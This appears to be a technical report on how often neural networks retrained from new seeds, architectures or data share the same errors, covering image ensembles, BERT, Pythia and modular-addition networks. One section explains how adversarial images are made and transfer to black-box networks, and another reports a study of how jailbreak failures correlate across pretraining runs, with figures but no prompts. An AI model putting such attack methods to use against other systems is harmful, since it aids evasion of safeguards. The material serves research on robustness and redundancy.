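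Raw disagreement is a poor measure of useful variety, because a bad network disagrees with a good one simply by making mistakes. Fort and colleagues therefore placed each network on a diversity–accuracy plane. One axis shows its accuracy, a, and the other shows its disagreement with a reference network divided by its own error rate, 1 − a. For a problem with C classes and a reference network of accuracy a*, they calculated how much two networks would disagree if their predictions were unrelated apart from their accuracies:

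disagreement = a*(1 − a) + a(1 − a*) + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1).

The first two terms cover pictures that only one network gets right, and the last covers pictures that both get wrong in different ways. With ten classes and 90% accuracy for both networks, the terms add up to 18.9% of pictures, or 1.89 when divided by the 10% error rate. The lower limit comes from a hypothetical copy of the reference network with some of its predicted labels changed at random. If the changes reduced accuracy from 90% to 80%, the copy would disagree with the original on about 11% of pictures, or 0.56 when divided by the copy's 20% error rate.

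At a given accuracy, networks trained from different random seeds were more diverse than any of the four kinds of variant, and the difference grew with harder images and stronger networks. Their diversity was still below the upper limit, which does not account for some images being harder than others.

The contrast was also large on unfamiliar input. Fort and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the ten labels. A measure of the spread among the networks' probabilities was 0.384 for networks trained from different random starts, 0.153 for versions saved during one run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three of the kinds of variant.

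Lion and colleagues asked how much of this variety requires separate basins. Earlier work had found that a network's basin is settled soon after training begins, so copies that continue from that point end up in the same basin even if they see the data in different orders. They trained a network up to this point, split it into five copies and finished training each separately. In another version, each copy also learned to imitate the output probabilities of a network from a different basin, a technique called distillation.

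| ResNet20 networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 93.0% | 73.4% | 55.4% |
| Five from one basin | 94.2% | 75.9% | 59.8% |
| Five from one basin, with distillation | 94.5% | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Five fresh starts | 94.4% | 78.2% | 62.9% |

A single basin thus provided more than half of the gain on its own, and nearly all of it with distillation. Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin holds enough variety for a strong ensemble, though training does not easily find it unaided. Their figures suggest a more modest conclusion, that distillation made the individual copies better but did not make them complement each other more. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the copies' average accuracy from 73.5% to 75.3%, but averaging then added 2.2 points, slightly less than the 2.4 it added without distillation. The researchers also tested whether distillation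 would help any ensemble, and it barely improved one made from fresh starts (78.4% instead of 78.2%). Perhaps distillation gives each copy some of the benefit that would otherwise come from averaging over fresh starts. With vision transformers, a newer type of network, the single-basin ensembles remained further behind.

These results weaken the link between basins and behaviour. They do not contradict those of Fort and colleagues, who made their variants from finished networks, whereas Lion and colleagues split theirs early. Which basin a network is in also depends partly on the arbitrary order of its hidden units. Earlier researchers had moved one trained network into another's basin just by reordering its units, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Lion and colleagues could not bring all five networks into a common basin this way, but the pairwise result is enough to show that two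 networks in different basins need not behave differently.

### Sixty thousand networks that differ only in their seed

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured the effect of the seed far more precisely. He trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with identical settings, each time for 64 epochs (passes through the training data), and repeated this for shorter training times. After 64 epochs, average accuracy was 94.42%. The best seeds exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than average, and the gap between the best and worst seeds was 1.4 percentage points. That is larger than the gap between the two leading methods for most of CIFAR-10's history, which has been less than one point.

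Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into two halves to find out whether some random seeds produce better networks. The best quarter of the networks on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, and the very best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Retraining many times and keeping the best network therefore selects for luck on one set of pictures. When training lasted only four epochs, however, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so some were in fact better.

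Jordan explains the pattern with what he calls independent errors. Let errᵢ be 1 if a trained network misses picture i and 0 if it gets it right. Training makes independent errors if, over many seeds,

Cov(errᵢ, errⱼ) = 0 for every pair of different pictures i and j.

Each picture has its own chance of being missed, εᵢ, and knowing that a network missed one picture doesn't help predict whether it missed another. In one of Jordan's examples, 36.2% of the networks got one picture right and 60.7% got another right. If the errors are independent, 21.97% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) should get both right. The actual share was 21.83%, a difference well within chance.

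A new seed then works like tossing 10,000 biased coins, one for each picture. The variance of the error rate on n pictures is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

which predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points. Jordan measured 0.149. From the small excess, he estimated that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

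This independence is between pictures, and two networks still tend to miss the same ones. If a picture has a 90% chance of being missed, two networks from different seeds will both miss it 81% of the time. The calculation is the same as for independently written programs, with pictures in place of inputs. Jordan's standard deviation of 0.145 points implies that ε(1 − ε) averages 0.0210 over the test pictures. Since ε itself averages 0.0558, ε² must average 0.0558 − 0.0210 = 0.0348. Two reseeded networks therefore both miss about 3.5% of pictures, some 11 times the 0.31% expected if they failed independently. When one network misses a picture, the other misses it 62% of the time. Their error correlation is about 0.60, so by the formula for the effective number of models, any number of reseeded networks is equivalent to at most about 1.7 independent ones.

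Comparing two such networks can still reveal many errors. Jordan builds on a finding by Jiang and colleagues (2021) that, for networks like these, the share of seeds choosing a label roughly matches how often that label is right. For example, among pictures that 30–40% of the networks call a cat, about 30–40% are cats. Two networks therefore disagree about as often as a single network errs, so one can estimate their error rate from unlabelled pictures. Here the disagreement rate and the error rate would both be about 5.6%. Since the two networks fail together on 3.5% of pictures, these rates imply that they give the same wrong label on about 2.1%. Checking for disagreement would therefore miss nearly 40% of either network's errors.

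Training methods also affect the chance of each error, and equally accurate networks can gain quite different amounts from being combined. Engineers normally flip, shift or partly cover the pictures during training. Jordan compared networks trained without these alterations to networks trained with them on only 20% of the pictures. Both groups averaged about 87.5% accuracy, but the variance between seeds was 3.5 times as high without the alterations. Combining many networks raised accuracy to 91.2% in the first group and 89.8% in the second.

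Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that all seeds are about equally good. Seeds can differ more when training is unstable, as when he adapted the language model BERT-large to a small new task, and when the test data differ from the training data (distribution shift). Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. With that much variation, a typical group of 50 networks would contain two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a percentage point, and an engineer could not tell which of them to use by testing them on ordinary photographs.

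Fort and colleagues found that the random starting weights had more effect than the random order of the data, while another group found the reverse. The ranking may not mean much, because tiny differences grow during training until their original source hardly matters. Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single bit in the starting weights and got as much variation as from a new seed, and Jordan confirmed this for sufficiently long training.

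### New architectures, objectives and training data

If networks that differ only in seed still share most of their failures, one can vary more than the seed. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 ImageNet networks. They paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with networks that differed from it in seed, training settings, architecture, training objective or training data. Their main comparison used only partners with 74–78% accuracy, so that a pair would not do better merely because ResNet-50's partner was more accurate.

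They measured how often exactly one network in a pair was right. If this happens on a share d of pictures and the networks' error rates are e₁ and e₂, then both networks are wrong on a share (e₁ + e₂ − d)/2, because adding the two error rates counts the joint failures twice.

| Partner of ResNet-50 | What differs | Exactly one right | Both wrong (calculated) | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
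| ResNet-50 | Seed | 8.5% | about 19.5% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | about 17.7% | 78.7% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 12.8% | about 17.7% | 78.4% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 16.9% | about 15.6% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data | 23.0% | about 12.6% | 83.4% |

If the networks failed independently, both networks in a pair would be wrong on less than 6% of pictures. Pairing ResNet-50 with a different architecture brought the rate of shared errors only slightly closer to that figure, and pairing it with the most different network closed about half the gap. The best pair was nearly 7 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 alone, although the other network in the pair was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50.

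When two networks' probabilities are averaged, the more confident network usually decides the answer, so differences between the networks help most when each is confident on the pictures it gets right. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found this pattern in the networks trained on different data. CLIP-S did better on human-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature, and each tended to be more confident than the other on the pictures that only it got right. Two ResNet-50s trained from different seeds did not specialise in this way.

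The ranking does not isolate the effect of data. CLIP and ALIGN were trained to match pictures with accompanying text, and they differed from ResNet-50 in objective and architecture as well as data. A vision transformer trained on a larger collection of labelled ImageNet pictures also differed in data, yet exactly one member of its pair was right on only 12.5% of pictures, about as many as with a new architecture. The two partners with the most distinct errors, ALIGN and a large version of CLIP, were zero-shot classifiers, which matched pictures to class names without training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP-S, whose last layer was fitted to those labels, shared more errors with ResNet-50. This suggests that learning from the same labels contributes to shared failures, though the networks differed in too many ways to be sure.

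Adding a less accurate model could also help. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.7% when the researchers combined it with a version of CLIP that was 63.3% accurate. But ResNet-50 combined with the MPL network scored 89.0%, below the 90.2% that MPL scored alone.

### Whether a larger network would do the same

An ensemble of four networks takes roughly four times as much computation to run as one of its members, and the same computation could run a larger single network instead. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared the two options in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks performed as well as a single wider network. For each picture, they calculated how much each option improved on a single ResNet-18's Brier score, which is the squared distance between a network's probabilities and the correct answer. The two sets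 of improvements had a correlation of 0.81, and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. They were about as similar as the improvements from two equally good ensembles, which means the ensemble and the wider network were mostly correcting the same mistakes.

In their second test, Abe and colleagues found that disagreement within an ensemble added little to the members' own probabilities as a sign that a picture was unlike the training data. Engineers often use disagreement as such a sign, and Fort and colleagues had found that it does rise on unfamiliar pictures. But each network's confidence in its own answer also falls on those pictures. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar pictures matched for the individual members' confidence, disagreement was nearly the same for both.

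Finally, they looked at accuracy under distribution shift. For single networks, a plot of accuracy on shifted pictures against accuracy on ordinary test pictures is nearly a straight line. Deep ensembles and ensembles of mixed architectures lay on this line, whereas an ensemble with some special robustness would lie above it. The ensembles did better on shifted pictures than their members, but only as well as one would expect from a single network with the same ordinary accuracy.

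Later theoretical work is consistent with this. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studies simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. It proves that once these networks have more parameters (adjustable numbers) than they need to fit their training data, an ensemble of them is nearly equivalent to a single network with the same total number of parameters. Its experiments with ordinary neural networks, which the proof does not cover, fit this result.

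One practical reply, which Abe and colleagues accept, is that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, while anyone can train the same network four more times, in parallel if necessary. Another reply draws on the experiments of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues. The mixed ImageNet ensembles in the 2022 study came from a pool of standard networks, so the result provides little evidence about pairs like ResNet-50 and ALIGN, which learned from separately collected data.

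Researchers also disagree about the theoretical meaning of an ensemble's average. A Bayesian gives each possible model a starting weight (together, these weights are the prior), updates the weights with the data, and averages the models' predictions using the new weights. Many researchers regard deep ensembles as a rough approximation of this average. Abe and colleagues object that the models in a true Bayesian average should show extra disagreement on unfamiliar data, which their ensembles did not. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues instead that deep ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging, provided that the prior is also fitted to the data. The measurements of which pictures deep ensembles get wrong are the same under either interpretation.

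### Why forcing networks to differ can hurt

If independent training leaves networks too similar, researchers can try training them together and rewarding disagreement. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, using 574 ensembles, four image datasets and four ways of measuring disagreement during training. They could also use each measure to penalise disagreement.

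Rewarding disagreement between members improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Penalising disagreement harmed more than half of the small-network ensembles, while 74% of the large-network ones did as well as before or better. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s had 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.1% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.2% with a strong one.

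This happens because training cannot aim the reward for disagreement at future mistakes, which are not known in advance. If four networks each give the correct label a probability of 0.99, they can disagree substantially only if at least one lowers that probability, which makes the average worse. Large classifiers are right and confident on most pictures, so the reward mostly encourages disagreement where there is no error to cancel. Small networks are unsure or wrong more often, so more of their disagreement can help. Abe and colleagues identified the test pictures that the reward affected most and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified the majority of them correctly.

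If this explanation is right, forced disagreement should help even large networks when they output numbers instead of labels, because numerical errors in opposite directions cancel. The researchers found that it could. Forced disagreement also did less damage to classifiers whose training discouraged high confidence, as the explanation implies.

They then looked at diversity that doesn't reduce accuracy. They combined existing networks into 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each with four members of similar quality. At the same average quality, ensembles that mixed architectures did slightly better than those that used only one. But the best ensembles consisted of the most accurate networks, even though these made very similar predictions. With decision trees, by contrast, the best ensemble was the most diverse one. Much of the older research on ensembles used trees,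 which helps explain why people expected diversity to work so well.

The objection applies only to rewarding disagreement and to choosing among networks that mostly learned from similar pictures. In their review of earlier studies, Abe and colleagues found significant gains for large networks only where additional training data was used, which agrees with the advantage of CLIP and ALIGN as partners. They also measured success by the ensemble's overall performance. Someone who wants one network to check another may accept a less accurate checker if it catches more errors, but a checker that disagrees mainly when the first network is right will produce false alarms.

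### Adversarial images that fool several networks

People can also cause shared failures deliberately. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network mislabel it. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's output and shifts each one slightly in the direction that favours a wrong label. This uses the same mathematics as training but adjusts the picture instead of the network's weights.

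A picture altered to fool one network, using that network's weights, often also fools networks with other seeds and architectures. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker can therefore target a network whose weights are secret by training a substitute and using pictures that fool the substitute. Transfer also makes an ensemble of networks trained from different seeds a weaker defence, because one alteration may fool most of them.

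Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to patterns in the training data. Ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label. Training favors any pattern that lowers the loss, so different networks learn many of the same ones. An attacker who changes one of these shared patterns to fool one network can therefore fool others as well.

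To test this, they altered training pictures until a network gave them a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The visible content of the training pictures did not match their labels, so the network must have learned from the faint alterations, which evidently contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats. Architectures that learned more from the altered pictures were also easier to fool with images made to fool another network, as one would expect if shared patterns cause transfer.

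In a published reply from the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that hardly transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them with the wrong labels learned almost nothing about ordinary pictures. Some adversarial images therefore exploit quirks of a single network, and a second network can catch them. Images that transfer are harder to guard against, because a second network trained on the same pictures learns the same faint patterns.

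## Language models retrained from a new random seed

Developers train a language model in two stages and can change the random seed in either. In pretraining, the network learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens (words or pieces of words) in a huge collection of general text, which produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Researchers usually call post-training "fine-tuning" when it prepares a model for one narrow task. Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computing that pretraining does, so researchers repeated it with new seeds first.

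### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli later gave the same task to nine models. The BERT copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

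The copies performed similarly on the standard test of 9,815 items. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label on 93.1% of items on average. Each copy was wrong on about 16% of items, and exactly one of the two could be right on at most 6.9%, so both were wrong on at least 12.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 2.6%. The error correlation was therefore at least 0.74, higher than the 0.60 for Jordan's image classifiers, which did not start from shared weights. All 100 copies were wrong on the same 526 items. Some of these items arguably have incorrect labels, while others require counting or knowing facts such as the length of a forearm.

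The second test, HANS, checks whether a model relies on a shortcut. In the training data, a sentence usually follows from another if it reuses the same words, so a model can do well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. HANS includes items where this fails. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On items that swap subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

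A copy that fails on one such swap tends to fail on others, whereas errors in Jordan's experiment were nearly independent between items. The copies therefore differ in ability, but a vote among them would not help. The average copy fails on 81% of swaps, and if all the swaps were equally hard, a majority vote of three random copies would fail on about 90%. Picking the best copy would help, but that takes a test like HANS, because the standard test does not distinguish the copies.

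*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up to this experiment, in which Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that used grammar and the copies that used the shortcut lay in separate loss basins. The basins matched the behaviour here, although Lion and colleagues' image classifiers showed that networks in different basins can behave alike. The match may have occurred because all the copies started from the same pretrained weights, so their hidden units probably stayed in the same order.

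### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave a general account of such results. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in a similar sense, because many pairs of numbers solve it and they give different values for x − y. In BERT's case, a rule based on grammar and a rule based on shared words can earn nearly the same score on the standard test and differ only under distribution shift, so chance helps decide which one a copy learns.

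D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which following the wrong rule improves performance on the training data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training photographs, so a retrained network would probably rely on them too. Structural failures therefore recur with every seed, while failures caused by underspecification vary. Both can appear in the same test, as with BERT on subject–object swaps, where the low average suggests that training favoured the shortcut and the wide range around that average reflects chance.

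To include the effect of pretraining, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, from five seeds and fine-tuned each base model 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. The researchers also tested the models on HANS and a dozen other stress tests, such as ones with added misspellings or negations. Scores on most of these tests varied far more, and both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected them. The standard score was a poor predictor of stress-test scores, with a rank correlation of 0.07 for HANS and at most 0.43 for any stress test. Scores on different stress tests were also mostly unrelated, so a model that avoided one shortcut was not generally better at avoiding others.

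Gender stereotyping also varied among models with similar accuracy. On a task that asks which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the models differed in how closely their links between pronouns and professions followed the actual share of women in those professions, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations.

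However, a spread in scores can come largely from the finite test set rather than from real differences between models. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small set of sentence pairs that might be paraphrases. For BERT-Base, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only 0.21 after he removed the variation due to the finite test set. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between the models.

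### Repeating the whole of pretraining

Most research on BERT had used the few copies that Google released, so it was unclear whether a finding applied to BERT's training method or only to those copies. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, therefore pretrained BERT-Base 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They also published a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, to estimate how much a finding might change with new seeds and new test questions. It repeatedly resamples both the pretraining runs and the questions, recalculating the result each time. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new runs.

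Repeated runs also let researchers measure how hard each question is for a given kind of model. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) estimates how often a model gets each question right, using ten pretraining seeds and five fine-tunings of each base model. Subtracting this frequency from one gives the difficulty θ(x) in Eckhardt and Lee's model, which was impractical to measure when programmers had to write every version of a program. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some questions, despite doing better on average.

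Pretraining a newer type of model this many times is expensive. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open language models, estimates that training with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars and gives this as a reason for training one copy of each model. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine runs for each of five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. That made 50 runs in all, including the originals, with saved versions from throughout training.

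Average scores were similar across seeds in 48 of the 50 runs. The two exceptions were 410-million-parameter models whose loss had suddenly spiked during training. Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency but compares the answers themselves. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four options, each chosen equally often, this would mean that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. By the same calculation, McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies had a kappa of about 0.9 on the standard test. The gap likely arose at least partly because the BERT copies shared their pretraining and the small Pythia models were often unsure of the answer.

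*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of grammar learning, likewise reports stable scores. It compares three seeds on more than 3,000 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and a training setup. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, though a tenth of the gaps exceeded 0.160. As with the average Pythia scores, models with similar scores may still fail on different sentences.

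### How seeds drift apart during training

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the PolyPythias runs to find out when models from different seeds become different. Given the start of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token s. If one run assigns the probabilities p(s) and another q(s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

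KL = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) ).

This measure is zero when the two runs make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. The researchers averaged it over 4,662 tokens of text, using five seeds for each model size.

For about the first 16 training steps, every model gives all tokens roughly equal probability, so the differences between models hardly change. Between steps 16 and 256, the models quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is. They then diverge sharply until about step 2,000, while they learn to use the preceding words. After that, they slowly become more alike again.

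The loss falls throughout, even while the runs' predictions become less similar. This is possible because inaccurate models can also be similar. Two models that have learned only token frequencies, for example, make nearly the same poor predictions. Agreement between the answers of PolyPythias models trained from different seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all giving the same wrong default answers at that point.

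Larger models became similar again faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. The runs agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the", and least on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. If the trend with size continues, large models trained from different seeds will make increasingly similar predictions. Training would then be more predictable, but combining the models in an ensemble would correct fewer errors. Fehlauer and colleagues tested no models above 410 million parameters, so their results don't show whether the trend continues beyond that size.

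### Where patterns of cognitive bias come from

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared how the base model, the post-training data and the fine-tuning seed affect 32 cognitive biases. One is anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer towards it. For each bias, they compared a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers to questions containing a possible trigger for it.

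Researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instruction data, which are example requests with suitable answers. They used three seeds for each combination, then tested whether the models' bias scores grouped better by base model or by instruction data. One measure, the silhouette score, is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for groups that overlap completely. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. Existing models built on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B also grouped by base model.

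The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, although a score of 0.104 still means that the groups overlap heavily. The effect of the seed is less clear. The average bias scores of the three retrained copies correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the released fine-tuned models. Itzhak and colleagues regard this as evidence that the original patterns survive, but correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation may come from their fine-tuning method, which saves compute by training only a small set of additional weights.

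The experiment also cannot show which aspect of pretraining matters. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and pretraining data, and each had only one pretraining run. Two runs on the same data might also have produced different biases.

### The same data with a new pretraining run

In October 2026, Chang, Kuo and colleagues published *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which used a safety test to separate the effect of the data from that of the training run. They took 25 data recipes, each a particular selection of pretraining text, and pretrained a model from three seeds per recipe. Each of the 75 base models then received the same safety training twice, with different seeds, giving 150 models of one billion parameters each. The researchers sampled 20 responses from every model to each prompt and recorded how often the model failed. They then calculated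 how closely two models' failure rates matched across the prompts, correcting for the noise from using only 20 responses.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run thus changed the pattern of failures much more than a new post-training seed did, and changing the data as well made little further difference. The three changes ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. Even repeating a run with the same starting weights and data order gave a correlation of only 0.844, so the seed itself was not what mattered. Tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic are enough to change the course of training, as a single changed bit did in image classifiers.

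The data had more influence on how often a model failed overall. The recipe explained an estimated 49% of the variation in average failure rates, the pretraining run 32% and the post-training seed 19%, although the uncertainty is large. But when Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using only one model from each, the result contradicted the overall averages 23% of the time.

The paper's title stresses the differences between runs, and a model's pattern of failures did identify its pretraining run among all 75 every time. But the similarities matter more to someone who wants a second run as a safeguard. At a correlation of 0.811, one model's failure rates account for about two thirds of the variation in the other's. Most of this agreement exists even without shared data, presumably because some prompts are hard for all these models, which also share an architecture and safety training.

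Suppose that two models each fail 30% of the time on average, with failure rates that vary between prompts by a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If their failure rates were unrelated, both would fail together 9% of the time. With correlation r, the joint failure rate is 0.09 + 0.09r, or 17.9% for models from the same pretraining run, 16.3% for models that share only a data recipe and 16.0% for models that share neither. Under these assumptions, a new pretraining run with the same data recipe removes less than a tenth of the joint failures. In the study's measurements, a model from another run on the same data similarly failed 93% as often as the first model on the tenth of prompts where the first failed most often.

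### Above one billion parameters

Chang and colleagues also tested models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. For models that shared only their data, the correlations were 0.784 and 0.770, compared with 0.814 for one-billion-parameter models trained on the same recipe. The correlations show no clear trend with size, and three small sizes are a weak basis for predictions about much larger models.

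The main evidence from larger models is *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Madaan, Singh and colleagues pretrained ten models with seven billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. Each run took about 15,000 hours of computing on an A100 AI chip. Depending on the benchmark, the standard deviation of scores across seeds was about 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

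These are average scores, but they allow a rough estimate of how far the errors overlap. If all the runs failed on exactly the same questions, their scores would not vary at all. If each run failed on its own random set of questions, the scores would have a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n the number of questions. Assume, as Jordan found for pictures, that failing on one question says nothing about whether the same run fails on another. Then

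error correlation = 1 − (observed standard deviation / standard deviation for random failures)².

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short text, accuracy was 70% on 10,042 questions. Random failures would give a standard deviation of 0.46 points across runs, but the observed standard deviation was 0.21, so the error correlation was about 0.8. The same calculation gives about 0.7 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The method does not work on a set of harder reasoning problems, because scores varied more than random failures would produce. The runs must have differed in overall ability on these problems, or failed on whole groups of related questions.

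By this estimate, models with seven billion parameters still shared most of their errors on two ordinary benchmarks. The estimate does not cover safety tests, and Madaan and colleagues studied base models without post-training. Chang and colleagues post-trained their models, but without reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and is a large part of training current models. Reinforcement learning might amplify small differences between pretraining runs or push every run towards the same behaviour. Chang and colleagues know of no earlier study that compared complete pretraining runs on a safety test, so nobody has yet shown how many of one run's safety failures a second run would share for models above one billion parameters.

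## Small networks that learn different algorithms for the same sum

The experiments with retrained language models compared answers and errors because nobody can yet read a language model's full method from its weights. Researchers can do this for some very small networks, often using modular addition as the task. In modular addition, the count starts again from zero whenever it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1.

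Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on addition modulo 59, which has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. They trained the networks on 80% of the questions and kept only the networks that answered all of the other 20% correctly. Among these equally accurate networks, they found two different methods, the Clock and the Pizza.

### Numbers on circles

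A network receives each number as an embedding, a list of values that training adjusts. At the start, the embeddings contain no information about order, so 7 is no closer to 8 than to 40. In many trained networks, the embeddings place the numbers 0 to 58 at equal distances around a circle. The position of a number a is

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk / 59.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the numbers follow one another in order, as on a clock. With k = 17, each number lies 17 places after the previous one, and because 59 is prime, the numbers still fill every place exactly once. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies. It computes a score for each possible answer c and outputs the answer with the highest score.

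### Adding angles or averaging points

The Clock method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the angles of the two numbers. The embeddings contain coordinates instead of angles, so the network uses the identity

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. On each circle, the score for an answer c is then

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)),

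which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. This method has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. The ordinary layers of a network, which add up their inputs with fixed weights, are poorly suited to that. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how strongly each input draws on the others, can multiply because its weights depend on the inputs.

The Pizza method averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

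midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. Both sums are 6 on the dial, so two opposite directions, like two opposite slices of a pizza, stand for the same answer. Doubling the angle brings them together. The 3 is at 90° and the 9 at 270°, and doubling gives 180° and 540°, which are both the position of the 6. Absolute values are enough for this step, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary layers can compute absolute values easily. The result is

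Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock score multiplied by the cosine of half the angle between the two numbers. For 2 and 4, which are 60° apart, the factor is 0.87. For 3 and 9, which are opposite each other, it is 0, and their midpoint is the centre of the dial. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 1 and 7 are also at the centre, so a single Pizza circle cannot distinguish the three pairs, although their sums are 12, 10 and 8. The Clock method still works for these pairs. For 3 and 9, it adds 90° and 270° to get 360°, the position of the 12.

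### Equal accuracy with different weak spots

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite. In exact arithmetic, one Pizza circle would therefore be enough. But trained networks only approximate the formulas, and a very weak signal can get lost in the noise. Additional circles help because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. One of the Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues examined had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The Pizza formula gives these factors for them:

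| Difference between a and b | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
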